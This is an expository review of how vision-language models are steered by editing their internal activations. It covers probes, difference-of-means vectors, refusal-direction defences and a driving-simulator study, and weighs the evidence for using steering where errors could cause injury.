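# Steering vision-language models through their internal representations: methods, guarantees and evidence for safety-critical use

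## What does it mean to steer a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about documents and draft descriptions of medical scans, and engineers have adapted the same design to output robot movements instead of sentences. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Steering changes the model's behaviour while it runs by editing the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, without changing the weights.

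An edit of this kind takes little compute to apply, and an operator can switch it off. Deciding whether to rely on one when a mistake could injure someone is much harder and requires some knowledge of how steering works.

### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of a road junction and asks, "What colour is the traffic light?" Most current VLMs pass this input through three networks in turn: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*LRCP*, 2026). LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many steering experiments, is a good example because its parts are simple.

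LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder is CLIP, a network trained on images and captions to give a picture and its caption similar vectors (ordered lists of numbers). According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 uses a 24-layer version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the photograph into a grid of 576 patches and computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The language model cannot use vectors of that length, so the projector converts them. In the larger, 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, the projector turns each patch's vector into 5,120 numbers, the length that this language model uses for words, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The projector is small. It has two layers in LLaVA-1.5 and was a single matrix in the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced.

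The projector outputs 576 visual tokens, vectors that each stand for a part of the image. Usage varies, and *ConvCue* (2026) applies the term to the encoder's vectors before projection. The model splits the question into text tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. It then joins the two sets of vectors into one sequence, image first, and passes it to the language model. A visual token from the patch with the traffic light does not start out as the vector for "light" or "red". Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the projector's output means nothing when decoded through the model's vocabulary.

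The language model does most of the work. In the 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5 it has 32 layers and holds, by Neo and colleagues' count, more than 95% of all the weights. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the sequence, and the vector for one token at one layer is an activation. The update is a sum:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the activation of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from the attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and $f_i^{l}$ comes from the feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) takes this picture from a 2021 analysis by Elhage and colleagues and describes the stream as a natural place to monitor and control the flow of information. The formula shows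 why, since anything an experimenter adds at layer 14 stays in the total that later layers receive unless one of them cancels it.

In LLaVA, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the word "colour" can receive information from the traffic-light patch, but the patch cannot receive any from the question. An edit to the visual tokens can therefore influence everything after them, while an edit at the last word of the question influences only that position and the tokens the model then generates.

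After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Red" might get 0.9 and "green" 0.06. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Steering changes an activation somewhere in this computation in order to change these probabilities.

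Some newer models feed image information into the language model at more than one layer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the activations in the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a related arrangement in the Granite models. In such models, editing the visual tokens at the first layer doesn't affect all of the image information, because some is added later.

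### Adding a direction and removing one

The commonest edit is addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this steering function the most popular.

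Researchers usually compute $v$ by averaging the activations on examples of a behaviour and subtracting the average on contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this for Llama 2, a text-only language model from Meta, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They wrote each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that showed the behaviour and once ending in the letter that showed its opposite. They recorded the activation at that letter, took the difference for each pair and averaged the differences. The two prompts in a pair were otherwise identical, so most of what they had in common cancelled out. They then added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

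The effect was uneven across behaviours, each tested on 50 held-out questions. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 gave the hallucinated answer (one that the input does not support) an average probability of 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the hallucination vector at a strength of 1, and 0.42 at a strength of −1. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, adding the vector slightly lowered the average probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Larger strengths made the model's free-form text worse, so the team kept to a narrow range.

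The same subtraction works on a VLM. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard refusal vector as the mean activation on image-and-text inputs the model refuses, minus the mean activation on those it answers.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and they average (2, 1) on refused requests and (0, 1) on answered requests. Subtracting the second average from the first gives $v$ = (2, 0), where the second coordinate is zero because it is the same in both groups. If a new request produces the activation $h$ = (0.5, 3) and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the edit adds (1, 0) and the activation becomes (1.5, 3). The first coordinate is now closer to the refused group's average, and the second is unchanged.

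The second basic edit, removal, subtracts whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}\, v$$

In the example, $h \cdot v$ is 1 and $\lVert v \rVert^{2}$ is 4, so the edit subtracts a quarter of (2, 0) and gives (0, 3). *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that removal can be written as an addition whose coefficient depends on the activation. Here the coefficient is −0.25, but it would change with the request.

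Addition applies the same shift to every input, so an activation of (2, 3), already level with the refused group, would go to (3, 3), beyond anything typical of that group. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the method's main limitations that addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the strength setting does not fully determine the result. Removal can also overshoot. If the two group means were (5, 1) and (3, 1), $v$ would still be (2, 0), but removal would set the first coordinate to 0, well below both means. The worked example avoids this because the answered group's mean is zero along $v$.

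Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied removal to images. To stop a model from mentioning an object, they took the language model's activation for the object's name and subtracted the component in that direction from the activation at every visual token where the component was positive. They scaled the subtraction by a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 is plain removal, but the best setting on LLaVA was 3.5, which reverses the component and makes it two and a half times as large. In practice, removing a direction and adding its negative can therefore overlap.

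The simplest demonstration that an edit can change what a VLM reports about a picture involves colour. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed a plain yellow-orange image to PaliGemma2, a VLM from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to get a vector for "red" from the text-only model that PaliGemma2 is built on. They then added the vector to the visual tokens at layer 20, leaving the image file and the weights unchanged. At low strength, yellow-orange remained the most likely answer. "Orange" peaked at a strength of 50, and beyond 75 "red" became the most likely answer. This is a toy experiment on one image, with a few more colours in an appendix, but it shows that a vector learned from text can change a VLM's answer about an image, and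 can easily make it wrong.

### Origins, and the alternatives

The method comes from text-only language models, although researchers in image generation were already shifting activations along a direction that made faces smile in 2016. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains networks, to find a vector that would make GPT-2 produce one particular sentence, with a separate search for each sentence. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) avoided the search by subtracting the activations for one short prompt ("Hate") from those for another ("Love") and adding the difference to the model's activations. With a wedding vector added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared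 with about 2% without it. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, and they averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues also developed similar techniques in 2023, and Arditi and colleagues identified a direction for refusal in 2024.

All this carried over fairly directly to VLMs, because most of a VLM is a language model. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, edits only the language part, after the projector, but it trains a small extra network to compute a different adjustment for each token.

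Steering is one of several ways to change what a model does. It intervenes in the computation between input and answer, whereas prompting changes the input, retraining changes the weights, and a filter inspects the finished answer and blocks it if necessary. Adding an instruction to the prompt also changes the model's activations, but indirectly, through attention. Prompting and steering can be combined. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests, the probability of a hallucinated answer was 0.52 with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that called for such answers, and adding the steering vector raised it to 0.87. Retraining Llama 2 on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two graphics processors, while computing a steering vector took under five minutes on one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also lists small data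 and compute needs among the method's attractions, although the paper is mostly about how the method fails. A filter can also require little compute, but it can only withhold a bad answer, not produce a better one.

Unlike prompts and filters, steering requires access to the model's internals. Panickssery and colleagues had to modify the software that runs the model so that it would save and change activations mid-computation. A customer using a model through a chat window or a text-only interface cannot do this, though the company that runs the model can. Published experiments therefore rely on models whose weights anyone may download, and these tend to be small. Zhu and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion weights, whereas the largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion.

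### Two meanings of "safe"

Papers on steering often claim that a method makes a VLM safer, but "safe" can mean two different things. It can mean that the model refuses harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon, or that its errors do not injure people when it helps to drive a car, interpret a scan or move a robot arm.

Zhu and colleagues studied refusal. They paired manipulated images with 100 prompts that tend to draw toxic text and 110 from collections of harmful requests, then measured how toxic the output was and how often the model complied. They also checked for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, and ran two general tests of visual question answering to see whether steering had damaged ordinary performance. The design is sensible for a defence against misuse, but it doesn't measure how often the steered model misreads a scene in a way that could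 hurt somebody.

That rate also cannot be inferred from the others. Refusing well depends on recognising harmful requests, but the question about the traffic light is harmless, and the danger is a wrong answer. A model could refuse every harmful request in the test set and still report a red light as green. Refusal is not a reliable fallback either, since a system that declines to answer as the car enters the junction may cause an accident. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use a low attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, to judge how often the model overlooks a collapsed lung. It would need results from the steered model on scans whose findings doctors have already established.

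## What do these models represent internally, and does it affect their answers?

Steering works on information that the model has already computed. If a VLM reports a red light as green, its vision encoder may have failed to capture the colour, or the colour may have reached the last layer and had no effect on the answer. An engineer who wants to correct the error has to know which happened, and usually uses a linear probe to find out.

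### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a property of the picture, such as whether it contains a pedestrian. To train one, a researcher runs labelled pictures through the VLM, saves the activation $h$ at a chosen layer for each, and adjusts a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ until

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for pictures with a pedestrian and close to 0 for the others. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only $w$ and $b$ change during training, and the VLM's own weights stay fixed. The probe's accuracy on new pictures then measures how well a flat boundary in activation space separates the two groups.

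Suppose again that activations have two dimensions and average (2, 1) when there is a pedestrian and (0, 1) when there isn't. A probe with $w$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = −1 gives the activation (1.5, 3) a score of 0.5 before squeezing. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a pedestrian. Since $w$ is a direction in activation space, a researcher can also add it to activations as a steering vector.

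A probe's high accuracy means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language processing, Belinkov (2021) notes that probes can extract significant information even from networks with random weights, and that a probe may memorise its training examples. To address memorising, Hewitt and Liang used a control task, which assigns labels at random so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A good probe does much better on the real labels than on the random ones.

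Another baseline is how well a probe can predict the same property from the input alone. In *CueClash* (2026), a probe at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-4B recovered the relative depth of objects with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. But the same kind of probe scored 0.87 when it received only the objects' exact two-dimensional measurements, and 0.86 at layer 0, before the language model had processed the input. Most of the depth information the probe recovered was therefore available from the two-dimensional layout of the image.

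### Decodable information and used information

Even a sound probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, because researchers train the probe separately, without using the model's answers. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and a pedestrian in the image shifts both, but the later layers respond only to the first. A probe on the second coordinate could be right every time, even though deleting that coordinate would not change any of the model's answers.

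To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find a feature's direction, removed it and measured how much the model's performance changed. Another method, activation patching, copies an activation from the model's run on one picture into its run on another.

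Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a vision transformer, the type of network that most VLMs use as a vision encoder. They trained it to count shapes, which it did perfectly on test images. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from an image patch containing an object with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping the patch's activation for one from a picture with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but a swap could change the prediction from one to two. The network has only 12 layers and a single task, so the details may not carry over to VLMs, but the result is a good reason not to choose a layer for steering by probe accuracy alone.

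In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in Qwen3-VL 8B, using diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows. They took the positions where a probe did better than chance and overwrote the activations there with an uninformative average. As a control, they overwrote the same number of random positions. For questions about an object's shape, overwriting the positions picked out by the probe at the language model's input reduced accuracy by 52 points more than the control did. At layer 35, it reduced accuracy no more than the control did.

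The results for arrow direction were harder to interpret. Probes could detect the direction, but the model answered only 53.9% of these questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Overwriting the signal could barely lower accuracy that was already near chance, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses it. The criterion for calling a signal decodable was also weak, since the best of many positions only had to beat chance.

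By contrast, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that robot models failed tasks after the removal of directions that probes had used to predict the robot's actions.

### Pedestrians, barrels and blinkers at 5 to 50 metres

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for road scenes. The study used CARLA, a driving simulator, to make sets of images that were identical except for one concept. Two sets varied whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present, and two more varied how many there were, from zero to four. The others varied which of a truck's blinkers was on, which side of the road a pedestrian was walking along, and whether a pedestrian or a bicycle was heading left or right. The objects were 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres from the camera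 (the road-side set began at 10), with 500 images per class at each distance. The test images came from a simulated town that was not in the probes' training data.

The researchers chose six models with fewer than 4 billion weights, because the computers in cars cannot run larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models. VST-SFT and VST-RL are two versions of VST, a model trained for spatial understanding. The first had only supervised training, and the second also had reinforcement learning. DriveFusionQA is adapted to driving.

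The team trained probes on every layer of the vision encoder, on the projector's output and on every layer of the language model. Saving a vector for every patch at every layer would have taken too much storage, so they averaged over all patches (average-pooling). This discards the layout of the scene, so for questions about left and right they also tried region-pooling, which averages the left and right parts of the image separately and joins the two averages. In the language model they also used the activation of the last token, from which the model produces its answer. They reported accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%.

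All six models encoded presence well at close range. Probes from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder onwards were almost perfect at 5 to 20 metres but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres a pedestrian occupied only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. Accuracy partly recovered in the language model, which also receives the question. In Ovis2.5 the rescaled accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last language-model layers, but stayed below the close-range result. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in under four seconds, so weak encoding at that distance is a practical concern.

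Accuracy for counts followed a similar pattern, jumping in the middle layers of the language model. In Ovis2.5 at 10 metres, the rescaled accuracy for pedestrians rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16.

The truck's blinkers show what the vision encoder and the language model each contribute. Probes on average-pooled activations could barely distinguish left from right anywhere in the vision encoder. At short distances, their accuracy then rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. Probes on region-pooled activations, however, had already reached around 85% in Ovis2.5's encoder at 5 metres. The encoder evidently kept the blinker's position in the arrangement of its patch vectors, and the language model converted this into an explicit "left" or "right". From 20 metres onwards, the encoder retained too little information for the language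 model to do this.

Accuracy for orientation never jumped in the same way. On the ordinary scale, where guessing gives 50%, probes on the last token at the last layer identified a pedestrian's direction with 60.5% to 66.7% accuracy at 5 metres. They reached 75% to 87% for the bicycle, a larger object. Specialised training made little difference, as both VST models and DriveFusionQA showed broadly the same patterns as the other models.

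To check the probes on real photographs, the team applied those trained on simulated images at 5 metres to road scenes from the nuScenes dataset with pedestrians between 2.5 and 7.5 metres away.

| Model | Pedestrian presence (168 images) | Pedestrian count (52 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 89.9% | 61.5% |
| VST-SFT | 97.6% | 90.4% |
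| VST-RL | 97.0% | 75.0% |
| DriveFusionQA | 97.6% | 82.7% |

The presence probes transferred well. The counting result is less certain, partly because the set is so small that each image accounts for about two percentage points. There was no equivalent test for blinkers, road side or orientation, or for pedestrians further away, where the simulated results were weakest.

### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

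Theodoridis and colleagues also asked the models direct questions about the same images. At 5 metres, InternVL3.5 identified the active blinker in 50% of cases, no better than guessing, while a probe on its last token was 99.9% accurate. DriveFusionQA also scored 50%, while its probe scored 89.2%. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL answered every blinker question correctly.

The team uses these comparisons to define two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the last layer does not encode the necessary information linearly, so both the probe and the model do badly. In a cognitive failure, the last layer encodes the information linearly, but the model still gives the wrong answer. The last layer is a sensible place to distinguish the two because only a linear step separates its normalised activations from the scores for each word, so information encoded there in a more complicated form can't affect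 the choice of the next word.

The name "perceptual" is slightly misleading, though, because information can be lost after the vision encoder has captured it. Theodoridis and colleagues consider the language model the main bottleneck for orientation at close range. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures at an earlier point, using a probe to count the black stones on a board from the vision encoder's output. If the probe counts 12 stones on a board of 12 and the model answers 9, the "vision gap" is zero and the "language gap" is three. This method counts any loss inside the language model as a language problem, which is more useful for deciding what to repair.

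If the activations for left-facing and right-facing pedestrians overlap at some layer, steering with a fixed vector won't separate them, because it shifts them all by the same amount. The model might answer "left" more often, but it wouldn't be right more often. If the vision encoder has lost the information, no later edit can restore it, and the system needs a better encoder, a sharper image or another sensor. If the information is present in an early layer but fades later, an edit at the early layer might help preserve it, but the driving study did not test this.

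Cognitive failures are more promising. At the last layer, the model's preference for "right" over "left" is

$$d(h) = u \cdot h + c$$

where $u$ is the difference between the output weights for the two words and $c$ is a constant. Adding $\alpha v$ to the normalised activation changes $d$ by $\alpha\, u \cdot v$, which is the same for every picture. That would cure a model that ranks the pictures correctly but leans too far towards one answer. If $u$ is perpendicular to the direction that separates the pictures, a fixed shift is useless, and the edit has to depend on what the probe reads in each image. By then the probe is doing the job of answering the question, and an engineer might as well use its output directly.

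Some cognitive failures may not need steering. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' scores for all of their roughly 150,000 vocabulary tokens, but forced it to rely on only a few. In many cases it nearly closed the gap by using near-synonyms and fragments of the answers, such as variants of "none" or "tw" for "two". The models had apparently split their probability among several versions of the right answer, so a wrong answer scored higher than any of them. Changing how the software chooses among tokens might fix that. However, the analysis used only 24 images per class, and the classifier found nothing useful for some orientation questions.

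*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tests repair more directly, using a synthetic task that involved comparing exact copies across images. Probes beat the models' answers by 15 to 25 percentage points in every model but one, and the gap remained after calibrating the answer scores. Amplifying the signal along the probe's directions at a single layer left the answers unchanged. The gap mostly vanished on matching tasks with real images, so this failure may be peculiar to exact copies, but it shows that a signal can be readable by a probe and still be useless for steering.

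### Steering along the probe's direction

Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether their probe directions affected what the models wrote. They asked for a short description of an image with the object at its closest distance, then repeated the request while adding or subtracting the probe's direction at the earliest layer of the language model where the probe was accurate. At the first layer, they edited only the visual tokens. For blinkers and road side, they worked at later layers and also edited the last token.

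Each model received 50 images per concept, with five steering strengths per image. An image counted as a success if at least one strength changed the description to the intended state and kept the rest of the description accurate. The team left out images whose original description did not mention the concept. The table gives successes out of the remaining images.

| Model | Pedestrian present | Barrel present | One to two pedestrians | One to two barrels | Active blinker | Side of road |
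|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 47/50 | 50/50 | 45/48 | 30/50 | 36/47 | 48/48 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50/50 | 48/48 | 36/48 | 20/47 | 26/31 | 43/49 |
| Qwen3-VL | 50/50 | 49/49 | 34/46 | 35/49 | 32/33 | 49/49 |
| VST-SFT | 50/50 | 46/46 | 47/48 | 35/49 | 37/38 | 49/49 |
| VST-RL | 50/50 | 38/38 | 36/46 | 29/45 | 42/42 | 43/49 |
| DriveFusionQA | 40/40 | 5/5 | 3/38 | 0/5 | 15/17 | 45/45 |

Steering did not produce the intended change for orientation, and the team gives no success rates for it. This would be expected if the probes never found a good direction for that concept. DriveFusionQA's result of 3 out of 38 is more surprising, because its activations encode the number of pedestrians well. The team suggests that training the model for driving may have weakened the link between that information and the text it generates, but cannot rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the result.

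These rates are impressive, but the scoring is generous. Anyone using a steered model would have to choose the strength in advance, and a best-of-five score does not give the success rate at any one strength. The study also reports no random-vector control, so it is hard to know how many pedestrians would have disappeared from the descriptions after any disturbance of the same size. Steering sometimes changed other parts of the description too. In a published example from Ovis2.5, the person disappears as intended, but a "stop sign" also becomes a "yield sign".

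More important for safety, steering in this experiment made correct descriptions wrong. Across the six models, at least one steering strength made the model omit a real pedestrian about 5 metres from the camera in 287 of 290 valid cases. Someone might use this direction to stop a model from inventing pedestrians, but a fixed edit would make the model less likely to report real ones too. The results are good evidence that the models use these directions, but they don't show that steering makes the models more accurate, because the study did not test whether it could correct a wrong description.

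### Image classes and the meeting of text and images

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of objects in LLaVA-Next, a model with 7 billion weights. They averaged the activations of its visual tokens and trained probes on the averages to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained on the outputs of dedicated vision networks.

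To test whether the model used this information, they computed difference-of-averages steering vectors for 50 random pairs of classes and added each vector to every visual token. A language model, whose ratings agreed well with human judgements, scored the resulting text for coherence and for how closely it matched the target class. Steering worked, and the changes were often related to the original picture. In one example, the description changed from a live chicken to a roast chicken at moderate steering strength and to a pizza at higher strength.

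Edits in early layers had more effect than edits in late ones. To see why, Rajaram and colleagues set all the visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This severely degraded the model's output in early layers but had a negligible effect on coherence after layer 12. They concluded that by then the model had already moved the image information into the text tokens. Coherence is a weak measure because a fluent description can still be false, but the weaker effect of late edits supports the same conclusion. The conclusion is also consistent with the driving study, which edited the last token when steering at later layers.

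The team then trained sparse autoencoders on both text and image activations and asked people to judge a sample of the features. The proportion of features that responded to the same concept in words and pictures grew in deeper layers, so text and image representations appeared largely separate in early layers and increasingly shared in later ones. Vectors taken from text changed the image descriptions no more than random vectors did, although the text-derived vector for "red" changed PaliGemma2's answer.

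*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) disputes that the convergence happens late. Its method generates an image to match the model's representation of a word, and the images already resemble the concept at layer 1. The two findings may be compatible, since text and images could share a direction for some concepts early on while most features remain specific to one or the other. Neither finding justifies assuming that a vector learned from text will work on visual tokens at an arbitrary layer.

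### What probes can miss

Pooling is the biggest limitation of the driving study. A low score on average-pooled activations may only mean that averaging erased the relevant information, and region-pooling restores only a left-right division. Choosing too few tokens can also leave out information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped activations between images of coloured squares to make a model reverse their order. Swapping only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer, because background tokens also carried information about order. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly.

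High probe scores can also mislead. In pilot tests, Yoshida and colleagues found probes that identified an object's colour almost perfectly by detecting whatever colour was in the patch, without locating the object. They solved this by adding diagrams without the object. Theodoridis and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing the directions of related probes. In most models, the probes for the presence of a pedestrian and the presence of a barrel pointed in similar directions, which suggests a shared concept of presence. The similarity was much lower in InternVL3.5, and the two orientation probes had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20, where 1 means the same direction.

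The study covered four concepts and left out night scenes for all of them except the blinkers. CARLA's images also have simpler textures and less varied objects than real streets. The patterns may differ in models with more than 4 billion weights.

Interventions can also miss effects, particularly when researchers measure only the next word. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), an edit at the words naming objects barely changed three models' immediate preferences among the possible answers. When the same models reasoned step by step before answering, the edit lowered their final accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points.

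## How are steering interventions built and applied?

Even after tests have shown that a model uses a certain direction in its activations, an engineer who wants to steer with it still has to choose the contrast examples that define the direction, the layer and tokens to edit, the steering strength, and whether to edit on every input or only on some. Any of these choices, made poorly, can make steering useless or harmful. Published methods differ mainly in how many of the choices they learn from data rather than leave to a person.

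### Choosing the examples, the layer and the tokens

A difference of averages captures everything that separates two groups of examples, including differences the engineer did not intend. If the red lights in a collection of photographs all appear at night and the green ones by day, the "red" vector will also push the model towards night scenes. Gan and colleagues limited this problem by comparing words within the same sentences.

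Well-matched examples can still mix several behaviours. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) tried to make two VLMs respond safely to twelve kinds of request. The safe response was to refuse nine of them, such as requests for help with a crime, and to refer the user to a professional for the other three, which were legal, financial and health questions. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in similar directions on different inputs, but vectors for refusal and referral did not. If the refusal vector were (2, 0) and the referral vector (0, 2), their average would be (1, 1). Adding that average while the model processes a harmful request would give half the intended push towards refusal, plus an unwanted push towards referral.

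The right layer to edit depends on what the edit has to change. The model may not yet represent the concept in early layers, and Rajaram and colleagues found that edits to the visual tokens have little effect in late layers.

Many teams try a range of settings on a tuning set and keep the best. Gan and colleagues tested all 96 combinations of 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions with known answers. For spatial questions in the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma2, the best combination used the earliest layer and highest strength tested, so a wider search might have found a better one.

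The effect of steering also depended on which tokens were edited. In the same model, averaged-difference vectors raised spatial accuracy by 7.3 percentage points when added to the text tokens, 2.7 when added to the visual tokens and 5.3 when added to both. In the 10-billion-parameter version, editing only the visual tokens lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. In PaliGemma2, image and question tokens attend to each other, so editing the question tokens can change how the model processes the image. LLaVA's one-way attention does not allow this, so the best positions may differ between designs.

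Confining an edit to one object can be difficult. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the visual token that most strongly activated a concept such as "cat" lay inside the cat's bounding box. It did so 20.1% of the time with CLIP as the vision encoder, and 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. Editing the patches where a pedestrian is visible could therefore miss much of what a CLIP-based model encodes about the pedestrian. These figures come from a small language model, and CLIP did better with larger ones, though never as well as DINOv2.

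### Choosing the strength, and when to steer

Steering has no effect if its strength is too low and damages the text if it is too high. In Parekh and colleagues' experiments, answers became noticeably worse at strengths of 3 and above with every steering method. For LLaVA-1.5, they chose the best setting below 3 that lowered response quality, as scored by another model, by less than 10%.

Steering strengths don't transfer between models, because a strength that barely affects one could overwhelm another. For vectors of length 1, Gan and colleagues searched strengths from 10 to 60 in PaliGemma2 but only from 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, an 8-billion-weight VLM whose activations are much shorter.

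A badly tuned steering vector can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Siyakumar and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether particular objects were present in images. It answered 84.5% of the questions correctly without steering, but only 56.2% with the averaged-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues, where guessing would give about 50%. Better tuning might have prevented this drop, but an operator could still deploy a badly tuned vector.

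An edit applied to every request also changes answers that had nothing wrong with them. Parekh and colleagues measured this on VLGuard, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. Adding a fixed refusal vector left only 5.2% of LLaVA-1.5's answers to harmless requests unchanged, compared with 87.4% for a conditional version trained to predict a vector of zeros for those requests. The fixed vector improved safety only slightly, lowering the average unsafe score from an already low 0.030 to 0.014. A different answer isn't necessarily worse, but the model that judged the answers preferred those of the conditional version 71.8% of the time.

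The condition that triggers steering can also be wrong. If it misses a harmful request, the model answers without steering, and if it flags a harmless request, steering disturbs the answer unnecessarily. Some defences use a separate risk detector to trigger the edit, while Zhu and colleagues use null-space projection to construct an edit meant to have almost no effect on harmless inputs.

### Vectors from the text-only model

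Because matched pairs of images are laborious to collect and sentences are easy to write, Gan and colleagues took their vectors from the text-only model that each VLM was built on. They wrote a small set of sentences for each of four concepts (spatial relationship, counting, attribute and entity) and marked an anchor word in each sentence. For spatial relationships, the anchor might be "left" in a sentence about a cup to the left of a plate. They then ran the sentences through the text-only model and computed the vector at each layer in three ways.

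The simplest method, mean shift, takes the difference between the average activations of the anchors and those of the other words in the same sentences. The second compresses the activations, because there are fewer sentences than dimensions, then trains a linear probe to separate the two groups and uses the probe's direction. The third runs the anchors through an existing sparse autoencoder and collects the features they activate most. A language model reads descriptions of those features and discards the irrelevant ones, and the team averages the rest. For all three methods, the team adds the resulting vector to the VLM's activations at the layer and strength that did best in the search.

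On spatial questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, mean shift raised the accuracy of the smaller PaliGemma2 from 76.0% to 83.3% and that of Idefics3 from 73.3% to 80.7%. Each gain is 11 more correct answers out of 150. The largest gain on counting questions was 3.3 points, or five answers. The paper's abstract attributes this gain to mean shift, but in the detailed results it came from the sparse-autoencoder vector, and mean shift gained at most 2.7 points. Overall, the best of 30 written prompts did worse than steering, and it lowered spatial accuracy in both PaliGemma2 models.

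The team then tested five other datasets with the same layers and strengths, reselecting only the token positions. Mean shift improved accuracy by 7.6 points on average. Much of that gain came from CLEVR, a test of counting computer-generated shapes, where Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.5 points. Before steering, Idefics3 had scored higher on Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR, even though Super-CLEVR is a harder counting test. Steering may therefore have fixed some problem on CLEVR other than an inability to count.

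It is also unclear why these vectors work. A vector for "spatial relationship" does not encode whether a particular cup is on the left or the right, so it can help only by making the model use information the model already has. The vector for "attribute" also improved spatial answers, so the effect may not be specific to the named concept. Neither of the two main result tables includes random vectors, which did as well as text-derived ones in Rajaram and colleagues' tests. The accuracy gains support the claim that text-derived vectors can help, but they are weak evidence that the named concept is responsible.

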